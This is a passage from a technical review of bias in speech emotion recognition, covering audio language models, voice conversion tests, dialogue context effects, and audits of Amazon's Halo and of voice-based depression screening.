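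*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight audio language models from 2025 or earlier by asking them which of two words, such as "emotional" or "logical", better described a speaker. The 1,370 clips paired women and men who said the same words in the same accent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of a stereotypically female adjective were 1.4 times as high for women as for men. With transcripts and typical male or female names in place of the recordings, the ratio was 1.09. Three of the eight models had no significant bias on the recordings. Calling someone "emotional" describes character rather than a passing mood, so these results are indirect evidence about emotion recognition.

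The team then sorted the recordings by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the stereotypically female adjective for 46.7% of the lowest-pitched eighth and 61.2% of the highest-pitched eighth. When the team lowered the high voices in steps, from a median of 219 hertz to 99, the share fell to 47.1%, compared with 46.6% for the low voices. All the models showed a gradual decline, which is good evidence that pitch affects the answers. The close match with the low voices is less impressive, because the team reported whichever step came closest to them.

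Holtermann and colleagues also found that their pitch-shifting software changed the answers even when the shift was too small to notice. For the lowest-pitched voices, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the stereotypically female adjective 25.2% of the time with the original recordings and 34.2% with the processed baseline. That 9-point rise is larger than the original 8-point difference between the lowest and highest voices. To avoid mistaking a processing artefact for an effect of gender, the team ran the comparison voices through the same software.

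The same precaution works for voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Researchers can convert a woman's clip into a man's voice and also into another woman's. If the model's emotion label changes in 30% of the first conversions and 22% of the second, conversion artefacts and differences between individual voices probably account for most of the changes, and gender accounts for at most about 8 percentage points.

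### When the correct label changes too

This control doesn't remove the effect of altered emotional cues. *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation* (2021) found that human listeners usually hear a clip as higher in arousal when its pitch is raised or when it is sped up. A system that gives a clip a higher arousal score after its pitch is raised may therefore be matching human ratings.

Designers of voice conversion software have to choose how to carry an emotion across to another voice. Suppose a man speaks at 120 hertz when calm and 170 when angry, and the software gives him a woman's voice with a calm pitch of 220 hertz. Adding the same 50 hertz for anger puts the angry clip at 270 hertz, while keeping the same proportion puts it at about 312. The two versions may not sound equally angry, so an emotion system could reasonably score them differently.

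Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a competition to hide a speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion, and say that preserving emotion makes the task harder. Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared two methods in one entry, *HLTCOE JHU Submission to the Voice Privacy Challenge 2024*. Voice conversion preserved emotion better, while transcribing the speech and synthesising it again hid identity better. A mixture of the two hid identity well, but an emotion classifier then had an average recall of only 47% on four emotions, where guessing would give 25%.

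The competition uses an SER system trained on unaltered speech to measure how well emotion is preserved. In a study of bias, this test would be circular, because a change in the system's answers after conversion could mean either that the conversion damaged the emotion or that the system depends on who is speaking. Human listeners can provide an independent check, though they may have their own stereotypes. The debiasing method *CO-VADA* also relies on conversion preserving emotion, because it adds converted clips to the training data under their original labels.

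### When the label stays the same

An unchanged emotion label doesn't prove that a model is fair, because the model may not have detected the change in the voice. Voice conversion usually keeps the source speaker's pronunciation, so it is a poor test of accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) synthesised six accents with similar audio quality and tested whether three audio language models could identify them. The models were right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, and nearly always answered "Mainstream US English". A model might still respond to an accent it can't name, but if its other answers don't vary with accent, it may be because it barely detects the difference.

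Asking a model to state a speaker's gender is also an unreliable way to check whether it detects gender. *The Voice Behind the Words* found that LFM2-Audio identified gender no better than chance, while Lameris and colleagues report that what appears to be the same model identified it reliably. In Holtermann and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o Audio refused to state a speaker's gender, yet it chose stereotypically female adjectives for 39% of the lowest-pitched voices and 46.5% of the highest-pitched.

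*Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) converted voices to sound gender-neutral and found that the models' answers leaned towards men as much as before. The speaker's apparent gender therefore probably did not cause this bias, and the paper suggests that the component that encodes the speech may be the source.

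## Experiments that change the words or the surrounding dialogue

An SER system can also overgeneralise from a speaker's words or from earlier dialogue. Researchers test for the effect of words by having a synthetic voice read positive and negative sentences, or by selecting recordings in which the voice and the words convey different emotions. They test for the effect of earlier dialogue by giving a system more or less of it and checking which turns the system gets wrong.

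### Positive and negative words in a synthetic voice

For their sentiment test, Derington and colleagues used CheckList, a toolkit that generates test sentences for text classifiers. They produced English sentences with positive, neutral and negative words, translated them into seven other languages, and had speech synthesisers read them aloud. The test uses up to 2,000 clips for each sentiment and language.

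For each emotion label, the team calculated how far a sentiment s moves the model's predictions in a language l:

shift(l, s) = share of clips with the label, in language l with sentiment s − share with the label, in all clips of language l

score(l, s) = shift(l, s) − average shift for sentiment s over the eight languages

A model passes if every score is within 7.5 percentage points of zero. Suppose negative words raise the share of "anger" labels by 20 points in English and by 5 points in each of the other seven languages. The average shift is 6.9 points, and the model fails because English is 13.1 points above it. But if negative words raised the share by 20 points in all eight languages, every score would be zero and the model would pass.

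Derington and colleagues chose this design to test whether models treat languages equally. A model that passes may therefore still label someone angry for calmly reporting bad news. The shifts would reveal more about this error than the scores. The team does conclude that models with good overall results may rely on shortcuts such as the sentiment of the text.

Relying on words isn't always a mistake, since raters hear them too. If someone says in a flat voice that their flight has been cancelled, listeners may well rate the remark as slightly unpleasant. A system that reports anger is overgeneralising. The synthetic clips have no listener ratings, so the test can't distinguish reasonable use of the words from overgeneralisation.

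### When the voice and the words disagree

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, looked for mismatches in existing recordings. They placed the words and the voice of each clip on the scales of valence (V), arousal (A) and dominance (D). For the words, they averaged published ratings of individual words. For the voice, they used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on podcasts. They then measured the distance between the two points:

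d = √((V<sub>words</sub> − V<sub>voice</sub>)² + (A<sub>words</sub> − A<sub>voice</sub>)² + (D<sub>words</sub> − D<sub>voice</sub>)²)

A statistical model sorted the distances into two overlapping groups, small and large, and the mismatch score is the probability that a clip belongs to the large-distance group. Two people judged whether the voice and words matched in 180 clips. Their judgements correlated with the score at 0.65, although they agreed only moderately with each other.

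The table shows how the odds of an error by OpenAI's GPT-audio change when the mismatch score rises by one standard deviation. The figures control for the true emotion, the clip's length, and how typical its words and voice are of an emotion.

| Corpus | Speech | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | Acted sentences | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| CMU-MOSEI | Opinions in online videos | 1.22 | 1.20 |
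| MELD | Scenes from *Friends* | 1.11 | 1.15 |

All of these except the 1.11 are statistically significant, but the effects are modest. If a model misclassifies 42% of turns, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises that to about 45%.

Jing and Laban argue that the model has trouble combining two conflicting signals. Their main evidence comes from eNTERFACE, where a mismatch increased errors only when the model was given the audio. In the other two corpora, the ratios were similar with and without audio, so a high mismatch score may partly reflect unusual wording. The results are also fragile. The MELD effect disappeared when they measured the voice with a different model, and the MOSEI effect disappeared when they counted refusals to answer as errors. Neither of the other two audio language models they tested showed a significant effect on MELD or MOSEI.

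In MELD, the odds of an error were 1.5 times as high for neutral turns with a mismatch as for neutral turns without one. These errors bear directly on overgeneralisation, because the model reported an emotion that the raters didn't hear. For angry turns, the odds ratio was 0.66, so a mismatch went with fewer errors. Both figures pool the tests with and without audio, so they don't show whether the words or the voice caused the errors on neutral turns.

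Giving GPT-audio the voice recording did not reliably improve its accuracy. On eNTERFACE, accuracy rose from 85% to 87% with a short prompt and from 81% to 91% with a detailed one. On MELD, it fell from 60% to 58% with the short prompt and from 61% to 54% with the detailed one. Yet the recordings contained useful information, because in 24% of the mismatched MELD turns the voice indicated the right emotion and the words were misleading. Jing and Laban give the example of "Oh, that's so Monica", which can be affectionate or sarcastic.

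### How much audio language models read

Researchers can estimate how far a model depends on words by giving it the transcript without the recording. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on speech from MSP-Podcast. The model's macro-F1 was 0.311 with the recording and 0.261 with the transcript alone, which is 84% of the score with the recording.

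That percentage somewhat overstates the role of words, because even a model that hardly recognises emotion scores above zero. In the same comparison, a general audio model that performed near chance scored 0.112. Measured from that score, the transcript accounts for about 75% of the improvement. The remaining 25% doesn't measure how much the model uses the voice, because the words and the voice can lead to the same answer.

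The team then used 21 other corpora to compare six audio language models with their own system, ASOM, which matches a recording against written descriptions of the possible answers. In 17 of the corpora, the words don't reveal the emotion, usually because actors say the same sentences in every emotion. On these, ASOM scored 0.419 and the best audio language model scored 0.281. On the other four, whose sentences do reveal the emotion, the best audio language model scored 0.550 and ASOM scored 0.494.

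Bellver-Soler and colleagues conclude that audio language models rely mostly on the words, while ASOM relies on the sound of the voice. The claim about audio language models is well supported for the six they tested, all fairly small and openly available. The comparison with ASOM is less fair, because the team had trained ASOM on emotional speech, including two acted corpora. Without those two corpora in its training data, ASOM's average score on the unseen corpora fell from 0.440 to 0.362.

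Training also seems able to reduce a model's reliance on words. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored only 0.156 on the 17 corpora with uninformative words, but 0.374 after the team fine-tuned it on 169,000 podcast clips. The model could evidently process the sound of emotion once training rewarded it. An instruction may not be enough, however. Jing and Laban cite an experiment by Billa in which the words and the voice conflicted, and audio language models followed the words even when instructed to rely on the voice.

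A model that relies mostly on words should be less likely than one that relies mostly on the sound of the voice to mislabel a high-pitched speaker as fearful. But it should be more prone to errors caused by wording, such as when text classifiers wrongly detected anger in African American Vernacular English. Neither kind of model seems fairer in general, since adding transcripts had mixed effects on the gender gaps that Pang and colleagues measured.

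### Scripted lines in both training and test data

A system that uses words can do well on a test simply because the same sentences appeared in its training data. eNTERFACE uses sentences that were each written to express one emotion. When Jing and Laban gave a simple classifier only the transcripts, its macro-F1 was 1.00 on eNTERFACE, 0.27 on MELD and 0.24 on MOSEI.

This may explain another of their findings. They trained conventional classifiers on six numbers: the valence, arousal and dominance of the words and of the voice. Unlike GPT-audio, these classifiers did better on mismatched clips than on matched ones, and the best was 96% accurate. Jing and Laban take this as a sign that mismatches are a problem only for models that process raw sound and text. But every reading of a sentence has the same three numbers for its words. A classifier can use them to identify the sentence and then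 assign the emotion that went with it in training, regardless of how the speaker sounds.

IEMOCAP has a similar weakness because about half of it is short plays, and all five pairs of actors performed the same ones. Holding out one pair for testing separates the speakers but leaves the same lines in the training and test sets. A system that also receives the earlier dialogue has a further advantage, because a few preceding lines reveal where the actors are in the play.

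The overlap probably inflates IEMOCAP scores for systems that use words. The size of this effect is unclear because none of the dialogue studies that follow reports separate results for plays and improvisations. It is likely to be smaller than in Atmaja and Sasou's Japanese corpus, where each sentence belonged to a single emotion, because two pairs of actors in IEMOCAP can perform the same line differently. Researchers could measure the effect by holding out a play as well as a pair of actors.

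### Emotional inertia and contagion

People often need the rest of a conversation to interpret a remark. "Yeah" can express delight or resignation, and "this is great" may be sarcastic if the speaker has just learnt that an order was cancelled. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2019) describes two patterns that a system can learn from dialogue. They are emotional inertia, a speaker's tendency to stay in the same emotion from one turn to the next, and emotional contagion, the influence of the other person's emotion. In one IEMOCAP dialogue, a woman frustrated by long unemployment looks for encouragement, and a man answers with sarcasm. He stays nonchalant throughout, which is an example of inertia, and his attitude turns her frustration into anger, which is an example of contagion.

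Emotional inertia, a speaker's tendency to stay in the same emotion, is strong in IEMOCAP. In *EmotionIC*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) counted 1,151 of the dataset's 1,623 test turns (71%) as part of a pair in which the speaker's emotion stayed the same. The share was only 33% in MELD, partly because its scenes are short and involve many speakers.

Suppose a system has to choose between anger and neutral, and speakers keep their previous emotion in 70% of turns. If the speaker was angry in the previous turn, the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of anger before the system considers the current turn. The system should report a change only if the evidence from the current turn favours neutral by more than 7 to 3. With six emotions, if the remaining 30% is spread evenly over the other five, each has a probability of 6%, and the evidence must favour one of them over anger by more than about 12 to 1.

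This rule makes the system more accurate overall but less accurate when emotions change. Suppose the system reduces each turn to an agitation score that averages 0 for neutral speech and 2 for angry speech, with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Current turn only | With the speaker's previous emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that keep the emotion | 84% correct | 92% correct |
| Turns that change it | 84% correct | 72% correct |
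| All turns | 84% correct | 86% correct |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row will see a gain of two points and miss the twelve-point drop in accuracy in the middle row, which includes customers who have just calmed down.

### Accuracy when the emotion changes

Real systems do have this weakness. Poria and colleagues report that DialogueRNN, a network that tracks each speaker's state through a conversation, correctly classified 69.2% of turns that kept the previous emotion and 47.5% of those that changed it. *Directed Acyclic Graph Network for Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2021) presents a newer model that correctly classified 58% of changed turns in IEMOCAP, also a lower share than for unchanged turns. It reports that DialogueRNN was 52.5% accurate on changed turns, higher than Poria and colleagues' figure. The two papers may count changes differently, since the newer one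 compares each turn with the same speaker's last turn, while Poria and colleagues refer only to the previous utterance.

Inertia may not be the only reason for the gap, because a turn in which someone's mood is changing may contain a mixture of emotions, which would make it harder to classify regardless of inertia. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same model on the changed turns with and without the earlier dialogue. If the model did better without it, the dialogue would be causing some of the errors.

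Using only transcripts, Liu and colleagues compared turns that match the speaker's own last emotion with turns that match the other person's. F1 was 77.1 for the first group and 49.8 for the second on IEMOCAP, and 72.6 and 61.1 on MELD. The second group also includes turns in which both people stayed angry, so 49.8 is not the score for changed emotions. Overall accuracy on IEMOCAP was 69.4%. If F1 is close to accuracy for the 1,151 turns in the first group, the model was right on only about half of the 472 turns outside it.

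Kaplan and Wermter (2026), in *SCoPE*, tried to make a system rely on the past only when the past is a good guide. One part of the system scores the emotions from the current words, voice and face. A second part predicts the emotion from the system's earlier estimates and the identity of the current speaker, without seeing the current turn. A third estimates the probability p<sub>shift</sub> that the emotion has changed. The system then combines them:

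final score = current evidence + β × (1 − p<sub>shift</sub>) × prediction from the past

Here β sets the overall weight of the past, and the team set it to 1.5 for IEMOCAP. If the prediction from the past favours anger by 7 to 3 and p<sub>shift</sub> is 20%, the current evidence must favour neutral by about 2.8 to 1 to outweigh it. If p<sub>shift</sub> is 90%, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1 is enough.

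On average, SCoPE raised weighted F1 over its baseline from 72.0 to 74.7 on IEMOCAP and from 63.4 to 65.7 on MELD. Kaplan and Wermter don't report accuracy separately for turns where the emotion changes, so it isn't clear whether the gain comes from those turns or from the easier ones. They acknowledge that the system may struggle with sudden changes. This is probably because the part that detects changes uses the same representation as the part that classifies the current emotion. If that representation doesn't capture a change in the voice, both parts will miss it.

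A comparison by Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *EII-SCL* may help explain why changes in emotion are hard to detect. They compared a model's internal representations of IEMOCAP turns with different emotion labels. Neighbouring turns by the same speaker were much more alike than other pairs, with a cosine similarity 0.36 higher. They were even more alike than turns in which one speaker expressed the same emotion. The team attributes this to emotional inertia, but there are simpler explanations. Most of the other pairs involve two different speakers or distant parts of the dialogue, and the network is designed to mix information between neighbouring turns. Neighbours would therefore look similar even if the speaker's emotion had changed completely.

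### How many earlier turns help

*Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (Jeong and Nyamathi, 2026) measures how performance depends on the amount of earlier dialogue. The system uses only transcripts and no later turns, so it could work during a live conversation. The table shows weighted F1, averaged over ten training runs.

| Earlier turns | IEMOCAP, 4 emotions | IEMOCAP, 6 emotions | MELD, 7 emotions |
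|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 79.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| 30 | 80.6 | 64.8 | Not tested |
| 50 | 80.7 | 64.6 | Not tested |
| 200 | 79.6 | 63.7 | Not tested |

On IEMOCAP, ten earlier turns provide most of the benefit of context, and anything beyond about thirty makes little difference. In four-emotion classification, context raised F1 by 22 points for sadness, 16 for happiness and 8 for anger. Jeong and Nyamathi suggest that angry people often use explicit words such as accusations or swearing, while sad people may say only "I see" or "I guess". Such remarks are ambiguous in a transcript. The speaker's voice might resolve some of the ambiguity, so a system that uses audio could gain less from context.

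The lack of any gain on MELD is harder to interpret. Jeong and Nyamathi argue that its conversations, which average fewer than ten turns, contain little context to exploit. However, when Jing and Laban gave GPT-audio the earlier turns for 704 MELD clips, balanced across the emotions, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 57.5% with transcripts and from 52.3% to 56.5% with both transcripts and audio. If the earlier turns changed whether the answer was right for a fifth of the clips, the standard error of each gain would be about 1.7 points, and only the second gain would be statistically significant. Still, the earlier turns in MELD probably contain useful information that Jeong and Nyamathi's simpler model couldn't extract.

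IEMOCAP's repeated performances of the same plays may also partly explain the contrast between the two corpora. If the system recognises a scene from the preceding lines, part of the 15-point gain from context comes from memorising the script. Jeong and Nyamathi accounted for whether speech was scripted when they studied words such as "well" and "oh", but they don't measure the gain separately for scripted and unscripted dialogue.

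### How earlier clips influence raters

Raters can also depend on context. Poria and colleagues note that annotators of conversational corpora usually see the surrounding dialogue, and Jing and Laban say the same of MELD. Raters need this context to interpret an utterance like "yeah", but as a result the labels already contain their expectations about how emotions develop. If raters assume that someone who was angry a moment ago is still angry, a system that makes the same assumption will be marked correct.

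Raters may also be influenced by unrelated clips they heard earlier, which psychologists call affective priming. After a furious argument, an ordinary remark from a different podcast might seem calmer by contrast, or it might seem tense because the rater is still on edge. Suppose each rating moves a tenth of the way towards the previous one. A clip that would otherwise be rated 4 out of 7 for arousal would get 4.2 after a clip rated 6, and 3.8 after a clip rated 2.

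Whether this matters depends on the order of the clips. If each rater hears them in a different random order, the influences largely cancel out when the ratings are averaged. If all the raters hear a conversation from beginning to end, they all make the same error, and neighbouring turns get labels that are too similar. The corpus then exaggerates emotional inertia, and a system trained on it predicts too little change. None of these dialogue studies measures the size of the effect. Researchers could do so by having one set of raters hear the turns in order and another hear them shuffled, and giving both sets a written summary of the conversation so that they have the same background information.

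### When context corrects an error and when it prolongs one

Context is most useful for correcting isolated mistakes. In a scene from MELD that Liu and colleagues analyse, a man explains that he has to check whether an apartment is available for a friend. A version of their model that classified each turn's emotion separately labelled two of his neutral remarks as fear and sadness. The full model, which also uses information about how emotions follow one another, labelled both correctly. But it still mislabelled the other speaker's disgust as surprise near the start of the scene, where there was little earlier dialogue.

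A mistake caused by a lasting feature of someone's voice is different, because the feature skews the evidence in every turn. Suppose a system uses the agitation score from the earlier example on two people who stay calm throughout a conversation. One has an average voice, and the other is naturally louder, which adds 0.5 to each of that person's scores. The system gives each emotion a 70% chance of continuing into the next turn, and it uses its own last label as the previous emotion.

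| Calm turns that the system labels angry | Average voice | Louder voice |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 16% | 31% |
| After a turn it labelled neutral | 8% | 18% |
| After a turn it labelled angry | 28% | 47% |
| Over a long conversation, with context | 10% | 25% |

Context reduces false alarms for both speakers, but the gap between them stays at about 15 points, so the louder speaker goes from having about twice as many false alarms as the other to two and a half times as many. Errors also last longer with context. After the system wrongly labels the louder speaker angry, there is a 47% chance that it will do so again on the next turn. A call-centre manager might find a run of "angry" labels more convincing than scattered ones, although the later labels partly repeat the first mistake.

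Earlier turns could reduce this kind of error if the system used them to estimate the speaker's usual loudness and adjust for it. This works only if some of those turns are calm. Otherwise, the system would mistake someone who has been shouting since the start of a call for a naturally loud speaker in a neutral mood.

None of the studies of mismatched speech or dialogue described here reports errors by gender, age, ethnicity or accent, so it is unknown whether a false "anger" label lasts longer for some groups than for others. An experiment could test calm turns by speakers from several groups, placing each turn once after the same angry exchange and once after the same neutral one. If the angry exchange raised the rate of false "anger" labels more for one group, the system would be combining the context with something about those speakers' voices or words. Repeating the test with only the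 transcripts would help to show whether the voices or the words were responsible.

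## Evidence from products and users

Call centres already use SER to judge their staff. In *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, an NYU Steinhardt interview, the media scholar Edward Kang describes call centres where operators can earn bonuses if the software rates their voices as pleasant enough. In *Gender and racial bias issues in a commercial “tone of voice” analysis*, Holliday and Reed (2025) name the Zoom Revenue Accelerator as another product that companies use to evaluate how employees talk.

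Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies transcribe job interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment. *Invisible Filters* (2025) lists audio processing among the techniques that video-interview platforms use to score candidates. Neither shows that employers judge candidates' emotions from tone of voice. Kang had heard proposals to use voice analysis in recruitment, lending and mental health screening, but didn't know of any widespread use.

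In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) used case management data from a health insurer to evaluate an Ellipsis Health model that predicts depression from both the words and the sound of speech. The best-known consumer example is Amazon's Halo, a wristband sold from 2020 to 2023 that told its owner how they sounded. The evidence for voice assistants is thin. Kang's nearest example is Moxie, a toy robot that talks with children, but it mainly tracks facial expressions and word choice.

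Public audits of these products are scarce. Holliday and Reed describe their 2025 study of Halo as one of the first linguistic studies of bias in such a system, and it came almost two years after Amazon stopped selling Halo. Pang and colleagues, among others, have tested commercial audio language models on emotional speech, but a call-centre product may use a different model, different labels and its own cut-off for "angry". Bias in call-centre products is therefore a plausible risk, whereas researchers have measured it in Halo.

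### Did Halo judge women's voices more harshly?

Amazon's Halo learnt to recognise its owner's voice from a few sample phrases, then picked out moments of conversation, rated them from negative to positive and from low to high energy, and chose adjectives to match. According to a Washington Post review that the Daily Herald reprinted, a negative, low-energy voice might be called "discouraged". Amazon said the feature would help customers understand how they may sound to others. In *Amazon Claims ‘Halo’ Device Will Monitor User’s Voice for ‘Emotional Well-Being’* (2020), the privacy group EPIC objected to the collection of voice data and to unproven algorithms, but had no figures on bias.

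The first hint of a gender difference came from two Washington Post reporters, Geoffrey Fowler and Heather Kelly, who compared several weeks of their own Halo results. Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s Halo Wristband Seems Pretty Terrible* quotes their warning that two people are too few to establish a gender bias.

In *Gender Biases in Tone Analysis*, Yeung, Iqbal and colleagues (2023) first tested Halo with a masculine and a feminine synthetic voice saying "I am feeling really ... today", with different words in the gap. With words such as "normal", Halo labelled both voices focused, knowledgeable and confident. About a fifth of the 122 emotional words changed the result, so the team needed recordings in which women and men said the same things.

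The team chose RAVDESS, whose 24 actors all say the same two sentences. They played 384 clips to a Halo through a loudspeaker, five times each because its output varied. The Halo gave three adjectives each time, making 5,760 in all. The team used published ratings to class the adjectives as positive, neutral or negative.

| Halo's adjectives | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All positive words | 76% | 49% |
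| All negative words | 15% | 40% |
| "Confident" | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| "Knowledgeable" | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| "Stern" | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| "Stubborn" | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| "Angry" | 0% | 0.6% |

The gap in negative words is 25 percentage points. Yeung and colleagues' test treated all 5,760 adjectives as independent, although each actor accounted for 240 of them. If any two adjectives for the same actor have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 239ρ). Even with ρ at 0.3, which raises the standard error from 1.1 to about 9.6 points, the gap is still 2.6 times the standard error. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of actors.

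It is less clear which sex Halo misjudged, but much of the gap may come from Halo missing men's unpleasant emotions. Half of the clips portray sadness, anger, fear or disgust, so an accurate system would use negative words for about half of them. Halo used negative words for 40% of women's clips, which was closer to half than its share for men's clips. When actors portrayed disgust, the median adjective was as positive as "confident" for men and as negative as "stern" for women. "Stern" is surely the better description of someone who is disgusted.

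Women also seem to have received undeserved negative words. For five of the eight acted emotions, at least a quarter of the adjectives Halo gave them were negative. Only four of the eight emotions are clearly unpleasant, so at least one of the five must be neutral, calm, happiness or surprise. The audit therefore shows a disparity but only partly supports the claim that Halo detected hostility in women who sounded pleasant. Yeung and colleagues suggest that Halo may have learnt stereotypes from its training data or relied on pitch, and recommend comparing its answers with those of human listeners.

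### A second Halo audit, by race and gender

Holliday and Reed used ordinary speakers instead of actors. They recorded 27 Black and 31 white people from the American Midwest reading three standard passages, then played the recordings to a Halo. This time they also collected its scores out of 100 for positivity and energy.

Positivity scores averaged 50.4 for women and 50.2 for men, and race made no real difference either. Holliday and Reed suspect that Halo calculated this score from a transcript, which would be the same for everyone. This doesn't easily explain the first audit, in which women and men also said identical words but received very different adjectives. Perhaps the adjectives depended on more than the positivity score, or perhaps people reading aloud at home read with too little emotion for a difference to appear.

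Energy averaged 46.5 for Black men and 47.0 for white men, and 46.4 for Black women and 46.8 for white women. Holliday and Reed call the racial difference moderate, with a Cohen's d (the gap divided by the standard deviation) of 0.47 for men and 0.37 for women. But a gap of half a point with a standard deviation of about 3.4 gives a d of only 0.15 for men, and the figure for women is 0.13. Their own test statistics agree with these lower values. For two groups of similar size,

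d ≈ 2t / √df

where t is the test statistic and df is the degrees of freedom. For men, 2 × 63.8 / √743,366 is 0.15.

A bigger problem is that the analysis has hundreds of thousands of degrees of freedom but only 58 speakers, apparently because it counts every voiced speech sound as a separate observation. If the speakers' average scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the racial gap would be about 0.5, as large as the gap itself. The study therefore doesn't establish that Halo gave Black speakers lower energy scores.

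The adjective counts have the same weakness. Halo labelled only Black men "irritated" (129 times) and only Black women "condescending" (51 times). But it also labelled the ten Black men "interested" 17,721 times, far too many for 30 short readings, so these figures probably count speech sounds too. All 51 uses of "condescending" could therefore come from a single sentence. Halo labelled only White women "miserable", "afraid" and "anxious", 1,761 times in total, which doesn't suggest that it applied unpleasant words only to Black speakers.

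### Voice screening for anxiety and depression

Software that screens for depression uses many of the same vocal cues as SER, although depression is an illness rather than a passing emotion. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) examined how well such software works for different groups and found mixed results.

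In their first study, 30 native English speakers gave talks and reported how anxious they felt. A simple model estimated their anxiety from pitch, loudness and two measures of unsteadiness in the voice. The team tested it on each person after training it on the others.

| Group | Speakers | Reported anxiety | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Black men | 3 | 44.3 | 51.3 |
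| Hispanic women | 2 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Hispanic men | 7 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| White women | 9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| White men | 6 | 51.8 | 51.9 |

The model overestimated Black speakers' anxiety by 7 to 8 points and underestimated Hispanic speakers' by 3 to 5. Its estimates for all six groups lie within two points of one another, so it was mostly predicting the average for everyone. That explains the errors better than a stereotype about anxious Black voices does. White speakers, who made up half the sample, were close to that average. Some groups had only two or three people, so the differences in reported anxiety may be due to chance.

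The second study used interviews with 44 women and 63 men. Questionnaire scores indicated depression in 17 of the women and 14 of the men. A neural network using all 88 acoustic features flagged only one woman and one man. Its results were almost equal for the two sexes only because it missed nearly everyone with depression.

The five features most closely related to depression, four of which measure pitch, were also among the 20 most closely related to gender. Because depression was more common among the women in this sample, a network could learn to treat a high voice as a sign of depression. It would then flag too many healthy women and miss men whose depression made their voices flat and slow. *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, a review, also describes a study of 61 older Koreans with major depression in which the vocal signs of the illness differed between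 women and men. A single rule for both sexes could therefore fail even if the training data contained equal numbers of depressed women and men.

Comparisons between groups also depend on the questionnaire that defines depression. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested one voice model on the same recordings of pregnant women using two questionnaires. The area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a depressed person above one who isn't) was 0.645 with one questionnaire and 0.510 with the other. Guessing would give 0.5. One questionnaire has more questions about physical symptoms, which pregnancy can also cause. A developer could report that the same product works or fails for pregnant women, depending on which questionnaire it used.

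### Lower scores for some accents

In a University of Washington study publicised in November 2026, two Google models and one OpenAI model scored recordings of the same scripts in five English accents. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers in interviews and tests.

The study measured how models score people, rather than how they classify emotion. A model might give a Nigerian candidate a lower score because it transcribed a word incorrectly, associated the accent with less competence or rated the speaker as less confident. Only the last resembles an error in emotion recognition. Whether pronunciation should affect the score also depends on what the score is for. It may be a legitimate criterion in a test of spoken English, but it usually isn't in a job interview for an accountant.

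Even a small difference in scores can matter when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a company invites everyone above a mark that 20% of American speakers reach. If a model scores equally good Nigerian speakers 0.3 standard deviations lower, only about 13% of them will be invited.

*VIBE* (2026), a test of bias in audio language models, gives some reason to expect smaller effects in hiring than elsewhere. Of its five tasks, reviewing a job candidate produced the least variation between accents, at 1.97 on its scale, compared with 8.25 for giving advice. These figures come from 24 people who speak English as a second language, so they don't show how the models treat such speakers compared with Americans. *VIBE* also doesn't measure emotion recognition. Together with the laboratory tests of accents, the two studies make accent bias in a commercial SER product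 more plausible, but no public audit has demonstrated it.

### Letting people test the system on themselves

*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the Danish experiment introduced earlier under Aslan's name. The 24 participants said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry or calm voice, saw where Wagner and colleagues' model placed each attempt on the chart of valence and arousal, and then discussed the results.

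The team took the similar results for teenagers and older adults as a sign that the model is fairly robust. The distances suggest a less flattering explanation. In the pilot study, the target for happiness was 0.4 on valence and 0.3 on arousal, so its distance from the centre of the chart was

√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5

The targets for anger and sadness were also 0.5 from the centre. If the main study kept these targets, a system that always answered "neither pleasant nor unpleasant, neither calm nor excited" would miss all three by 0.5. The model's average error was 0.47 to 0.59 for happiness and 0.44 to 0.59 for anger, depending on the speakers' age and language, so it did about as well as that system would. It did better for sadness, at 0.29 to 0.40. Equal results for young and old speakers therefore mean little for happiness and anger, because the model did poorly for both groups.

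Some participants noticed that the system confused emotions with similar arousal, such as happiness with anger or calm with sadness. One teenager tried to sound happy and was labelled sad, then raised their voice in anger and was labelled sad or calm. The participants weren't actors, and no listeners judged how they sounded, so some of these errors may be due to their acting. In interviews, eleven participants spontaneously described emotions as mixtures, such as happy and angry at once. The experiment had no target for such mixtures, so an accuracy score would not reflect this problem. Seven participants wanted SER to support human specialists rather than make decisions alone.

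### Is emotion something a machine can label?

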